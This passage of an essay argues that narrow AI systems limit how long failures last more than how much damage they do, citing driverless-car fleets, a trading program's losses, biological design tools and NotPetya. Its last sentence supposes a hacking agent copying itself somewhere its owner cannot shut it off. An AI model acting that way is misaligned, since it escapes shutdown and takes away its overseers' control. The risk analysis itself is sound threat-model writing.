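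Copies are also a problem for driverless cars, because a software fault may be in every car in a fleet, whereas a careless human driver endangers the people nearby. Most faults would still cause one crash at a time, since the cars meet the triggering situation at different moments, but a bad update or a remote attack could affect the whole fleet at once.

Sector rules often keep a narrow system's reach small. A broker that enforces a financial limit caps how much a trading program can lose, and SMARS shows how large the losses can be without one. Biological tools are harder to limit in this way. The tool only produces a design, but if someone used that design to make a pathogen that spread between people, the tool's narrowness would not limit the spread.

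The reply is more convincing about permanent loss of control. SMARS couldn't prevent Knight from disconnecting it, and NotPetya couldn't invent a new way to spread once companies had fixed the flaws it used. Narrowness therefore limits how long a failure lasts more than it limits the initial damage. Hacking agents are the main exception, because their one skill is finding new ways into computers, and a sufficiently capable agent could use that skill to copy itself somewhere its owner can't switch it off.
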